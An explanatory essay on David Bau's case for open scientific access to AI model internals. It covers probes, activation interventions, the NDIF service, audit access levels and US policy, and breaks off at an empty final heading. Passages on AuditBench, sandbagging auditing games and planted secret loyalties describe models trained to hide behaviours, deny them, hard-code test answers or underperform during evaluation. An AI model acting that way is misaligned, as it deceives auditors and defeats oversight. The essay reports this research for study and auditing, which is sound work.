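# David Bau's case for open scientific access to the internals of AI models

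## Why studying an AI model takes more than its answers

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, works on interpretability, research that explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Since 2024 he has argued in essays, talks and a policy submission that scientists outside the AI companies must be able to inspect and alter the calculations of large models. He also argues that the two usual ways of distributing a model don't support this well. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which returns answers but hides the calculations. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the training data and code private.

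Before becoming a researcher, Bau worked at Microsoft from 1993 to 2000, partly on the Internet Explorer browser, and at Google from 2004 to 2015, where he created the Google Talk messaging service and later led teams on Image Search. He then earned a doctorate at MIT, held a fellowship at Harvard, and joined Northeastern in 2022. He also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which he and his colleagues launched in 2024 with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation so that researchers can work on the internals of large models remotely.

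Some of his lab's early money came from funders worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, first supported his research in April 2022. That November, it recommended $562,128 over two years for work on interpreting language models, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The same programme paid for a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, Sam Marks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023). Open Philanthropy (2024) added another $1,095,017. Bau later disagreed with some safety researchers, but he and they share funders and, to a large extent, worries.

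### What is inside a model, and who can reach it

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, converts each one into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer combines these numbers with its weights (or parameters), which are numbers set during training. The weights stay the same for every user and every question, and anyone who has them can run and change the model.

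Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for one particular input. Gradients measure how fast an output, such as the probability of the word "approve", would rise or fall if a single weight, activation or input number changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train a model, and researchers can use them to find which parts of the input or the network an answer is most sensitive to. Weights, activations and gradients together make up the model's internals.

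Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into levels by the experiments each one permits. Bau is one of the paper's 21 authors.

| Level of access | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the outsider's choosing | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search automatically over prompts |
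| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Steer that search by the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the model, but no copy of the weights | Use gradients, read and change activations, train the model further |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision in development |

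The access in the third and fourth rows allows the same experiments on the model but differs in who holds a copy. Bau's proposals fall in the third row, as do the more generous forms of structured access, which is safety researchers' term for controlled use of a model through an interface that withholds the weights. The last row is separate because a developer can publish the weights without disclosing anything about the data.

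### A loan refusal, step by step

In a June 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Bau gave the example of a woman who asks a model whether it turned down her loan application because of her gender. The model replies that it does not know her gender. Bau gives this reply almost no weight, because developers train models to keep signs of gender bias out of their text, so the denial would appear whether or not it was true. He gives slightly more weight to the "chain of thought", the running notes that many models generate before an answer. He thinks these notes deserve an audit, but they are also output and are shaped by the same training.

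Bau reduces the investigation to two questions: what information does the network contain, and what does it use?

A probe addresses the first. It is a small classifier that receives only the model's activations and learns from labelled examples to predict a property such as gender. In its simplest form it computes p = σ(θ · h), where h is the list of activations, θ is a list of numbers that the probe has learned, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe has to be simple because a large one might work out gender from faint hints itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Bau's example in the interview was a Harvard project by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes of this kind on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 2,400 synthetic conversations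 labelled by the user's gender. The best probe predicted gender correctly in about 94% of the conversations held back for testing.

If a probe does as well on the loan model, the reply "I have no idea what gender you are" looks false, but that does not prove that the model discriminates. An application contains a first name and perhaps a pronoun, and a network with thousands of activations per token will carry traces of almost anything in its input. Later layers may never use the activations that the probe reads. In a class that February, Bau (2026) distinguished the information that is present from the information that determines the output.

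Answering the second question requires an intervention, an experiment that changes an activation or weight to see how the output changes. The researcher finds a direction v in the activations that separates "female" from "male", then runs the same application twice, once with the model unchanged and once with h + N·v in place of h at chosen layers, where N sets the size of the change. If the decision changes, and keeps changing in one direction over many applications, the model was using its representation of gender, and the shift in the approval rate measures how much. Mounk suggested switching the represented gender in the interview. Bau agreed and extended the idea to a patient with a ten-megabyte medical history and to a prospective business partner, where it would be hard to rewrite the whole file for the other sex.

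The Harvard team found that the probes that read a user's attributes most accurately are not always the best at changing the model's answers. They trained a second set of probes on a different token, the last one of the user's own message, and these read gender slightly less well, at 91%. The team then used each set to shift the model's activations and asked GPT-4 to match the resulting answers to "male" and "female". The second set succeeded on 93% of questions and the first on 80%. With 30 questions, that is a difference of four, which would mean little alone, but Chen and colleagues found the same ordering for age, education and socioeconomic status. One intervention also had an effect that few people would have thought to test for. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set its representation of the user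 to low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights existed.

Interventions can also mislead. If an intervention has no effect, the researcher may have picked the wrong direction. A strong enough intervention can push the activations to values that no real application would produce.

### What a changed prompt can show

An outsider without any of this can still edit the application and see whether the decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this method and applied it to seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They kept the attributes that made a significant difference but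 were seldom cited in the model's written reasoning. Gender was such an attribute in five of the seven models, and the effect favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

So black-box access is enough to answer the applicant's question, at least in the aggregate, and to show that the model's stated reasons are incomplete. But the method can only find attributes that a person or a model has proposed varying. Edits also tend to change more than the experimenter intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for that reason. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that their black-box approach is not enough to separate the exact causal routes.

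*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which Bau co-authored, measured bias in a model's answers to a medical question both by altering its activations and by changing the prompt. The researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced the gendered words with "patient". As the model processed each summary, they inserted the activations for "Male" or "Female" from a one-line sentence, at double strength, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes more often for "female" patients, by 3.5 ± 2.2 percentage points averaged over four wordings of the question. Stating the gender in the prompt gave almost the same gap, 3.6 points. For race, the gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 ± 5.8 points with altered activations and 4.3 with the prompt. The researchers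 suspected that explicit wording might conceal bias, and the larger gap may be an example, but its margin is too wide to be sure.

It did show where the model represented gender, which was mainly in the middle layers. Changing a single layer could turn a generated patient from female to male while leaving the rest of the case description largely unchanged. Knowing the location gives anyone who wants to repair the model a place to start, and prompting does not reveal it.

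This study's choice of model also illustrates Bau's complaint about access. A bias in GPT-4 prompted the work. The model made 97% of its invented rheumatoid arthritis patients female, compared with about 66% of real patients. GPT-4 is closed, so Ahsan and colleagues experimented on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and first had to check that it had a similar bias.

### Do auditors need the internals?

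In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues applied such considerations to audits, the structured evaluations outsiders use to look for risks in an AI system. As far as the public knew at the time, external audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. The paper named three families of methods that need more than that.

An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to an input would bring the model closer to failing, instead of guessing and querying again. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising inputs on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors also have reason to train a model further, or fine-tune it. Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back, so an auditor who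 cannot fine-tune the model may never learn that the ability is there.

The third is interpretability, which affects what an audit can establish. Queries can prove that a model has a particular fault, but no finite number of them can rule it out. The paper's example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model does not pander to political views than any number of sample conversations. This is the loan case in reverse. Finding information in the activations does not prove that the model uses it, but its absence would be strong evidence that the model does not. The weakness of this argument is that a classifier may fail because it is a poor one, not because the information is missing, and the paper itself calls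 the methods imperfect.

All this was a survey and an argument, not a trial comparing auditors with different levels of access. There was also a respectable case for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the necessary minimum and lists three advantages: it works on systems of any design, it carries less risk than stronger access, and its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Experiments that alter a model's activations don't necessarily show how it would behave in practice.

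White-box tools have not done well in later direct comparisons with black-box tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. Marks, the former postdoc in Bau's lab, was by then at Anthropic and was a co-author. An AI investigator questioned each model by chat, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those with the toughest training against confession.

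This does not refute the 2024 argument, since an auditor with white-box access can use every black-box tool too, but it shows that more access does not guarantee better results. Part of the problem was how the investigator used the tools. In one case, the white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant to the hidden behaviour (writing code that merely returns the expected test answers), but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. The most successful tools also required more access than an ordinary chat window provides, because they fed the model raw text or dictated the start of its reply.

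Black-box methods can also fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five such methods never detected a loyalty planted in a model unless the auditor already knew whom the model served.

Neither kind of access worked well in a blind exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify those. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. The probes gave better evidence than the prompts but also raised false alarms. Once the team could fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. Only one team did the auditing, so these scores are weak evidence of how often each method works. However, training on a single correct worked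 example restored full performance in every model that had been hiding it. This training sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing, so it is better for restoring hidden abilities than for detecting them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for now. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but an outsider can do it without having a copy of them. OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 when Bau and his co-authors wrote their paper on audits.

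## 2024: access without released weights, and the building of NDIF

In 2024 Bau explained how outsiders could work on a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model. He made the case in a blog post in March, a memo on 4 July and a talk on 20 July, while his team was building NDIF to show that this was possible.

### Two options, and what is wrong with each

In *The Right Kind of Openness for AI*, Bau (2024) called the choice between open and closed AI a "false dichotomy" that both camps promote. He argued that companies that keep their models closed are right to worry about misuse and exfiltration (the copying of weights out of the system meant to hold them), but wrong to imply that the only remedy is to hide everything behind a service. He agreed with advocates of open AI, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, that transparency and competition bring large benefits, but thought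 they were mistaken to assume that publishing a model's weights guarantees those benefits.

Bau is dissatisfied with both because the industry has become expert at making these systems, but nobody understands them more than superficially. He thinks the long-term risk to humanity comes from that ignorance, so he judges a way of distributing AI largely by how much understanding it is likely to produce.

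In his July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau applied this standard to each option. If a model is closed, independent researchers cannot examine its internals, so only a few people with similar perspectives scrutinize the largest systems. Power and knowledge collect in a few companies, and when a new kind of fault appears, the rest of society is badly placed to explain or fix it.

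Publishing the weights removes that obstacle, but nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released. People have used it to produce child sexual abuse material, and the company has no practical way to stop them. Bau adds that open models leave nobody accountable for the damage. He gives little argument for this, and it isn't obvious, since Stability AI is known to have released the model and a legislature could make the company liable.

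Bau proposed instead that a host run the model and let outsiders experiment on it there. He imagined a network of hosts, some with extra protection for closed models and some run by neutral third parties. Neutrality matters because a firm that builds products on someone else's model may not want to show its data to a developer that could become a competitor. He wanted common standards and services that would give companies a reason to offer more transparency, without ruling out either open or closed models.

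### A hotel without its computers

Bau argues that neither option provides resilience, which the memo defines as sustained adaptability to unanticipated challenges. He found an example on the way to his July talk at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world and closed Zurich airport, where his flight landed. His hotel's management system had also failed, so the staff could not look up reservations, open rooms with the electronic keys, or control the lights and heating.

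In *Resilience and Interpretability*, Bau (2024) used the hotel to distinguish three ideas. Reliability is good performance on average, and developers measure it with benchmarks. Robustness is good performance in rare or hostile situations that somebody has anticipated, and developers test for it by attacking their own systems. Resilience concerns what happens when something goes wrong that nobody anticipated. It is a property of the people and institutions around the software as much as of the software itself.

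By the afternoon the hotel was partly working again. An employee rode the lifts and opened doors with a master key, the front desk allocated rooms on paper, and a separate card machine took payments. Bau noticed that the staff had recovered wherever they understood what the automated system had been doing, had enough control to do it another way, and had the power to act. By power he meant that the hotel trusted them to make decisions, such as whether to believe a guest who claimed to have paid already.

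The lights and heating met none of these conditions. All night the lights kept coming on and the heating kept going off. The front desk told Bau that they did not understand what the system was doing, could not control it, and could not safely cut the electricity.

He then matched each condition to work in AI. For understanding, he described research on how a language model recalls that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Some of its layers turn the list of numbers that represents his name into another list that carries facts about him. For control, his lab edits the weights in those layers so that the model names a different instrument. The lab used the same method on an image generator that drew only men when asked for doctors. It found the lists of numbers for male and female doctors, spent a few minutes searching the line between them for a point that gave an even mix, and rewrote the model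 to use that point. Power involves culture and law as well as technique, and Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* describes it as people's "right, responsibility, and expectation of controlling AI".

The hotel example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bau drew. The staff knew nothing about the software's internals, but they knew what job it did and could get guests into their rooms using keys and paper. A bank whose loan model failed could go back to human loan officers without anyone examining the model's activations. Interpretability matters more in cases like the lights, where people have no substitute for the system and must find out what it is doing. The case for interpretability therefore gets stronger as organisations hand over work that their staff can no longer do themselves.

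CrowdStrike's failure also counts against part of the memo's case for shared hosting. Two weeks earlier, Bau had listed automatic model updates as an advantage because a host could respond quickly to a newly discovered risk. The update that stranded him was meant to provide the same sort of quick protection. A host with that ability could also break everyone's model with one bad update, which is a reason to want several hosts.

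### Harms that nobody can reverse

Bau's hotel lost a day's work and he lost a night's sleep, but adapting afterwards was worthwhile because almost everything could still be put right. That is not true of every harm, and Stable Diffusion is an awkward case for the theory. In the talk, Bau said that his lab's editing methods could remove an image generator's tendency to create nude images. But an edit affects only the copies that somebody chooses to edit, and a person who downloaded the original to make abusive images has no reason to accept the corrected version. Even if Stability AI understood the fault perfectly, it could still have neither control nor power over those copies.

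Hosting would help because the host could edit or withdraw the model to prevent further harm through it, but this would not help people already harmed. If the first serious accident or attack were catastrophic, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, the ability to adapt later would be worth much less. Society would have to prevent such a harm, and prevention falls mostly under what Bau calls reliability and robustness. Access to internals can aid prevention by helping auditors find dangerous abilities early, but that is an argument for better audits and does not depend on resilience.

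Bau presents resilience as a complement to testing, so the objection limits his argument without defeating it. Resilience is most useful against faults that nobody predicted but that do their damage gradually, like a bias that appears after thousands of loan decisions, and least useful against a single irreversible disaster.

### Free to download, expensive to run

Power also depends on money. Bau told the FAR.AI audience that training a large foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) takes about $100 million of electricity, while adapting one takes about $1,000. The same companies do both, so the high cost of training shields them from competition in adapting models. He gave no source for these figures, and $100 million was closer to the total cost of training a leading model at the time, with electricity a small part of it. His argument requires only that training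 cost far more than adapting, which it did.

Publishing a model's weights lets other people adapt it, but they still need hardware that can run it. Meta was about to release Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Bau put the download at 1.6 terabytes and said the hardware for even a small experiment would cost about $2 million. He called such models "effectively closed". The 1.6 terabytes assume four bytes per weight. Researchers often use two, which halves the total to 810 gigabytes, but storing that would still take eleven of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) that well-equipped labs use.

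*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper describing the system Bau's team built, puts the practical limit for such labs at about 70 billion parameters. For larger models, researchers have to split the weights across several machines and design their experiments around that split. They can rent the machines, so a single experiment does not cost $2 million. But they still have to do the engineering work, and they have to reload the weights whenever they start a new session.

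Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to see whether research was falling behind, and recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each. They graded the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% covered models that scored below 40%, even though much more capable models became available during that time. The team suggested that engineering and infrastructure might be partly responsible.

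Limited hardware can't explain the whole gap. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU and runs on a single GPU. Many researchers who could have used it evidently chose a weaker model, perhaps so they could compare their results with earlier work on an older one. A free service for very large models removes the hardware obstacle, but it does not give researchers a reason to change models.

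### From a laptop to a shared model and back

The National Science Foundation's $9 million grant for NDIF runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the agency had committed about $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois provides the main computers, and Northeastern writes the software. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a free Python library, and NDIF runs them on models hosted on its own machines.

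One of the paper's examples is an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same family as the 405-billion-parameter one. The researcher gives the model the words "The truth is the" and sets three activations in a middle layer to 10. This inverts the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The researcher writes the intervention in three lines of code, using the notation of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks.

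The laptop downloads an outline of the model rather than its weights. The outline is enough to name the model's layers and check that the requested changes have the right dimensions. NNsight turns those three lines into an "intervention graph", a description of the experiment that another computer can carry out, so the laptop does not have to run the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the graph in terms of the model's own calculation, C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows that link them. The researcher's experiment is a second, usually much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join it to the model:

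- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, take values from the model and pass them to the researcher's operations.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, take the researcher's results and pass them to the model's operations.

The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so a researcher can use a reading from layer 10 to change layer 20, but cannot use a reading from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run. In the loan experiment described earlier, a getter would read the activations h, the researcher's graph would add N·v, and a setter would write the sum back. Another getter would then collect the probability of approval.

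To run the experiment remotely, the researcher adds the instruction "remote=True". NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which forwards it to the machines that already have the chosen model in memory. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, each group of processors holds a slice of the weights, and every group receives the whole graph. Together they run the model and carry out the requested operations at the points the researcher specified. NDIF gathers the results and notifies the laptop, which downloads only the values the researcher asked to save. For the loan experiment, that could be one number per application.

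Several researchers can share one loaded model because each intervention applies only to its own request. Anthropic had already built Garçon, an internal tool for remote experiments that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues identify as one of the closest precedents. Garçon lets users run arbitrary code, which makes sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. Garçon shows that a closed developer could give its own staff remote access to internals by 2021. Giving outsiders such access is harder because the developer also has to trust them or prevent them from copying the weights.

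### How much faster is the shared service?

NNsight has no clear speed advantage when researchers use their own hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with three other libraries on models with 1.5 to 8.5 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four libraries took about a third of a second to alter activations for a batch of 32 examples.

The team tested the shared service, NDIF, on a family of models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a conventional research cluster, the time needed to load a model rose almost in proportion to its size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so its users avoided this wait but had a roughly constant communication delay. In these tests, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

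The paper also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers across volunteers' computers. The two ran an unmodified model at about the same speed. NDIF was much faster for interventions, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer, where they are altered and sent back.

These results are good evidence for sharing, but the benefit depends on what a researcher is doing. A group that works on one model for several days loads it only once, and after that, using NDIF adds communication delay without saving any loading time. The benefit also shrinks if NDIF has not yet loaded the requested model.

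People with their own machines now have faster tools than NNsight. In its developers' tests on a single GPU, *vllm lens* ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives. The developers acknowledge that it is less flexible than NNsight and expect a planned version of NNsight to close the speed gap.

### What NDIF offers now

In his July 2024 talk, Bau recruited early users to test the service on Llama 3 405B. By April 2026 NDIF was generally available and free for research. According to its *Get Started* page, it offered several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. It also advertised an image generator and gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and users could request other models on demand. The service had made big models easier to study, but it did not always keep up with the newest ones. Its largest Llama model was by then nearly two years old.

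According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware, and people who don't write code can run experiments through the Workbench website. NNsight is still under development, and the *nnsight* page on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, lists a new version from November 2026.

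NDIF listed 32 research papers that had used it. The papers' subjects include how models represent the same concept in different languages and how models reason about other people's beliefs, according to the team's poster for neuroscientists, *NDIF*. The number of papers does not show how many projects needed a model too large for the researchers' own lab, which would be the best measure of whether NDIF has solved the problem Bau described.

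NDIF started with open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Mistral because OpenAI and Google had not opened ChatGPT or Gemini to outside research, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called the lack of access to closed models a key limitation. They argued that companies could adopt the system while keeping their weights secret, and encouraged them to adopt it.

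NDIF had not offered any closed models by April 2026. It did offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, but OpenAI had already published that model's weights. NDIF has therefore put Bau's answer to the cost problem into practice, but has not yet tried his answer to the problem of recall, because people could still download the same weights elsewhere if NDIF withdrew every model. Experiments on NDIF also don't change the model that a bank or hospital is using, so they give researchers understanding and some control but little of what Bau calls power. For that he needed developers to cooperate or governments to apply pressure, and in March 2025 he and three co-authors took the case to Washington in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025).

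## From 2025: the appeal to Washington and the defence of basic research

The White House had asked the public for proposals for an AI Action Plan, and the paper was one of the replies. Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company. Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI systems for companies and governments, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads an MIT group that works on making AI follow its users' values. Most of them stood to gain from the proposals, the first of which was sustained funding for projects such as NDIF.

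Bau's case in 2024 was about resilience, or society's ability to cope when AI fails in ways nobody foresaw. The goal of the 2025 paper is American "dominance", the word used in the executive order that commissioned the plan, and the paper doesn't mention resilience. It proposes keeping weights private mainly to stop competitors copying them, whereas the concern in the 2024 memo was abusive images. The practical proposal stayed the same. Bau also kept the older argument, and Bau's list of talks includes one to a federal working group in May 2025 about building leadership in AI and one on resilience at a computer security summit that October.

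Still, the two arguments can lead to different policies. A country that wants resilience has reason to let outsiders inspect its models whatever other countries do. If a country mainly wants to stay ahead of China, it has less reason to do so once Chinese companies stop publishing their models' weights, and it may prefer to keep foreign scientists out.

### Biochemistry and AOL

Bau and colleagues supported the claim about dominance with two analogies. The leading companies in biology, they wrote, succeed because they understand genes and chemistry, not because they breed new species blindly or guess at medicines, and AI companies will need to understand neural networks in the same way. This is reasonable as a long-run forecast. But doctors used anaesthetics and lithium for decades with little idea of how they worked, and relied on experience and trials to learn what was safe. An AI company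 can likewise sell a model that it has tested well but doesn't understand.

The other analogy is AOL, which sold internet access to millions of Americans and looked unbeatable 25 years earlier. AOL bet on controlling access, and lost to companies such as Google and Amazon that helped people make sense of the open web. Bau and his co-authors thought that OpenAI and the other closed developers were repeating the mistake. But the analogy uses "interpretability" in a different sense. Google organised pages that other people had published, and kept its own ranking methods secret. Its success shows how much a company can build on open material, but not that a company must understand how its own product works inside.

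By August 2026, the closed companies had not declined as AOL did. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, described the best Chinese open-weight models as edging closer to the top American models, which were still ahead.

### Why researchers were studying a Chinese model

The paper's most concrete complaint was about reasoning models, which work through a long internal monologue before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and published the weights. According to Bau and his co-authors, OpenAI's models were better, but interpretability research on reasoning had concentrated on R1 because OpenAI exposed none of its models' calculations. They concluded that Chinese AI now led the latest work in interpretability.

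They gave no count of papers, but Bau's own work fits the description. He had co-written an audit of bias in DeepSeek's model that January, and he launched ARBOR, a project in which several universities study reasoning models using NDIF's tools. Anyone could join through public discussion boards, and more than 30 people took part early on, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*. They discussed topics such as deception and how a model checks its own steps and backtracks. Bau wanted the work done in public because he thought each lab would otherwise open every new model separately and look at the same basic things, which was slow and costly.

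These examples also show the flaw in the conclusion. When a group in Boston studies R1, a Chinese model, the researchers and their expertise are still American. However, OpenAI's secrecy did prevent them from studying the better model.

Part of the complaint became outdated in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss reasoning models. Scientists could now examine an American reasoning model, though not OpenAI's strongest. The paper had also called Meta the only US company to release large models openly, which was wrong even in March 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had released a model with 314 billion parameters a year earlier, and Nvidia one with 340 billion in June 2024. The paper was right that the developers of the leading American models mostly kept them closed.

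The forecast about China was more accurate. Stanford HAI named Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet. A later version of Kimi led the open-weight models on one independent index in December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The Record covered their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Bau and his co-authors had predicted that openness would attract developers, but they expected the advantage to come from interpretability, which the chairs did not list as a reason.

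The chairs called the trend a security risk. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A broad enough ban could affect NDIF, which is federally funded and offers DeepSeek-R1. Researchers also can't count on Chinese companies to keep publishing weights. In mid-November Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

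### A standard that no company has to adopt

Bau and his co-authors called their alternative "open inference", inference meaning the running of a trained model. They compared it to the web, where a company keeps the code on its server secret but anyone can read the code it sends to a browser. As on NDIF, outsiders would run their experiments on the provider's system without receiving the weights, and the provider would monitor them and limit their downloads. They claimed in one passage that this rules out copying, and in another that it minimises the risk.

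The standard would also need enough computing power inside the system for scientists and start-ups, and stable, neutral rules of access, so that a business could depend on it. The paper made three recommendations to the government:

- Fund interpretability research and infrastructure such as NDIF over the long term.
- Set up a working group at NIST, the US standards agency, to write technical standards for computational transparency (the ability to inspect a model's calculations) and for the security of models.
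- Have the National Science Foundation and the departments of energy and defence provide computers for interpretability research, with priority for work on the most advanced systems.

None of these proposals would require a company to give anyone access to its models' internals. The paper blames the companies for the lack of access, but it proposes money, computers and a standard that they could ignore. A later memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, cites the proposed working group and would add some pressure on companies. It proposes that federal agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI, for example by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. The memo acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to rank systems by how interpretable they are.

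The Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), the plan drew more than 10,000 public comments, so nobody can trace the call for this programme to Bau's paper. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and wider access for researchers to private computing and models. It included no working group on interpretability standards and did not ask developers to expose their models' internals.

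DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, with NIST's AI centre as a partner. DARPA (2026) presents it as a way to fill research gaps that private industry neglects because the work has no immediate commercial use. In its report on the programme, DARPA also says it hopes to get frontier companies to invest in the research. The programme partly meets the first recommendation, since the government is now paying for interpretability research, though for national security purposes.

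The NSF also funded a different kind of openness. It committed $75 million, more than eight times NDIF's grant, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights. Nvidia committed another $77 million to the project.

### Is any mystery beyond reach?

The paper's boldest claim is that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had warned that next to a superhuman AI "we'll be the three-year-olds". Bau and his co-authors replied that people can always open an AI and inspect its calculations, which they can't do with a cleverer human opponent. They cited research that extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to chess grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. This is a real result, but it doesn't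 show that the lessons won him the title, and extracting a few concepts from a chess program is much less than fully explaining a language model.

Researchers who can inspect every number in a model may still not understand it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues point out that several common interpretability methods, including probes and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

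The best test of the claim so far comes from Anthropic, whose interpretability researchers have the weights of their own models and have tried for years to explain them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team would turn from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team was having more success translating models' internal activity into text. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

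This doesn't refute Bau and his co-authors, who can always answer that the right tools don't exist yet. But because that answer is always available, their claim is little help in guiding policy. Anthropic's experience shows that access is not the only obstacle, because its team had all the access it could want. It also supports the more modest claim that partial understanding is already useful enough for a company to run monitors based on it.

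Researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about how well neural networks could be understood. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, McGrath's company, had long been pessimistic about understanding them in detail, but in October he argued that researchers had been misreading a structure that was more orderly than it looked. One of his examples was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. He now thought it was detecting a V shape found in both. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

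### Spectacles and telescopes

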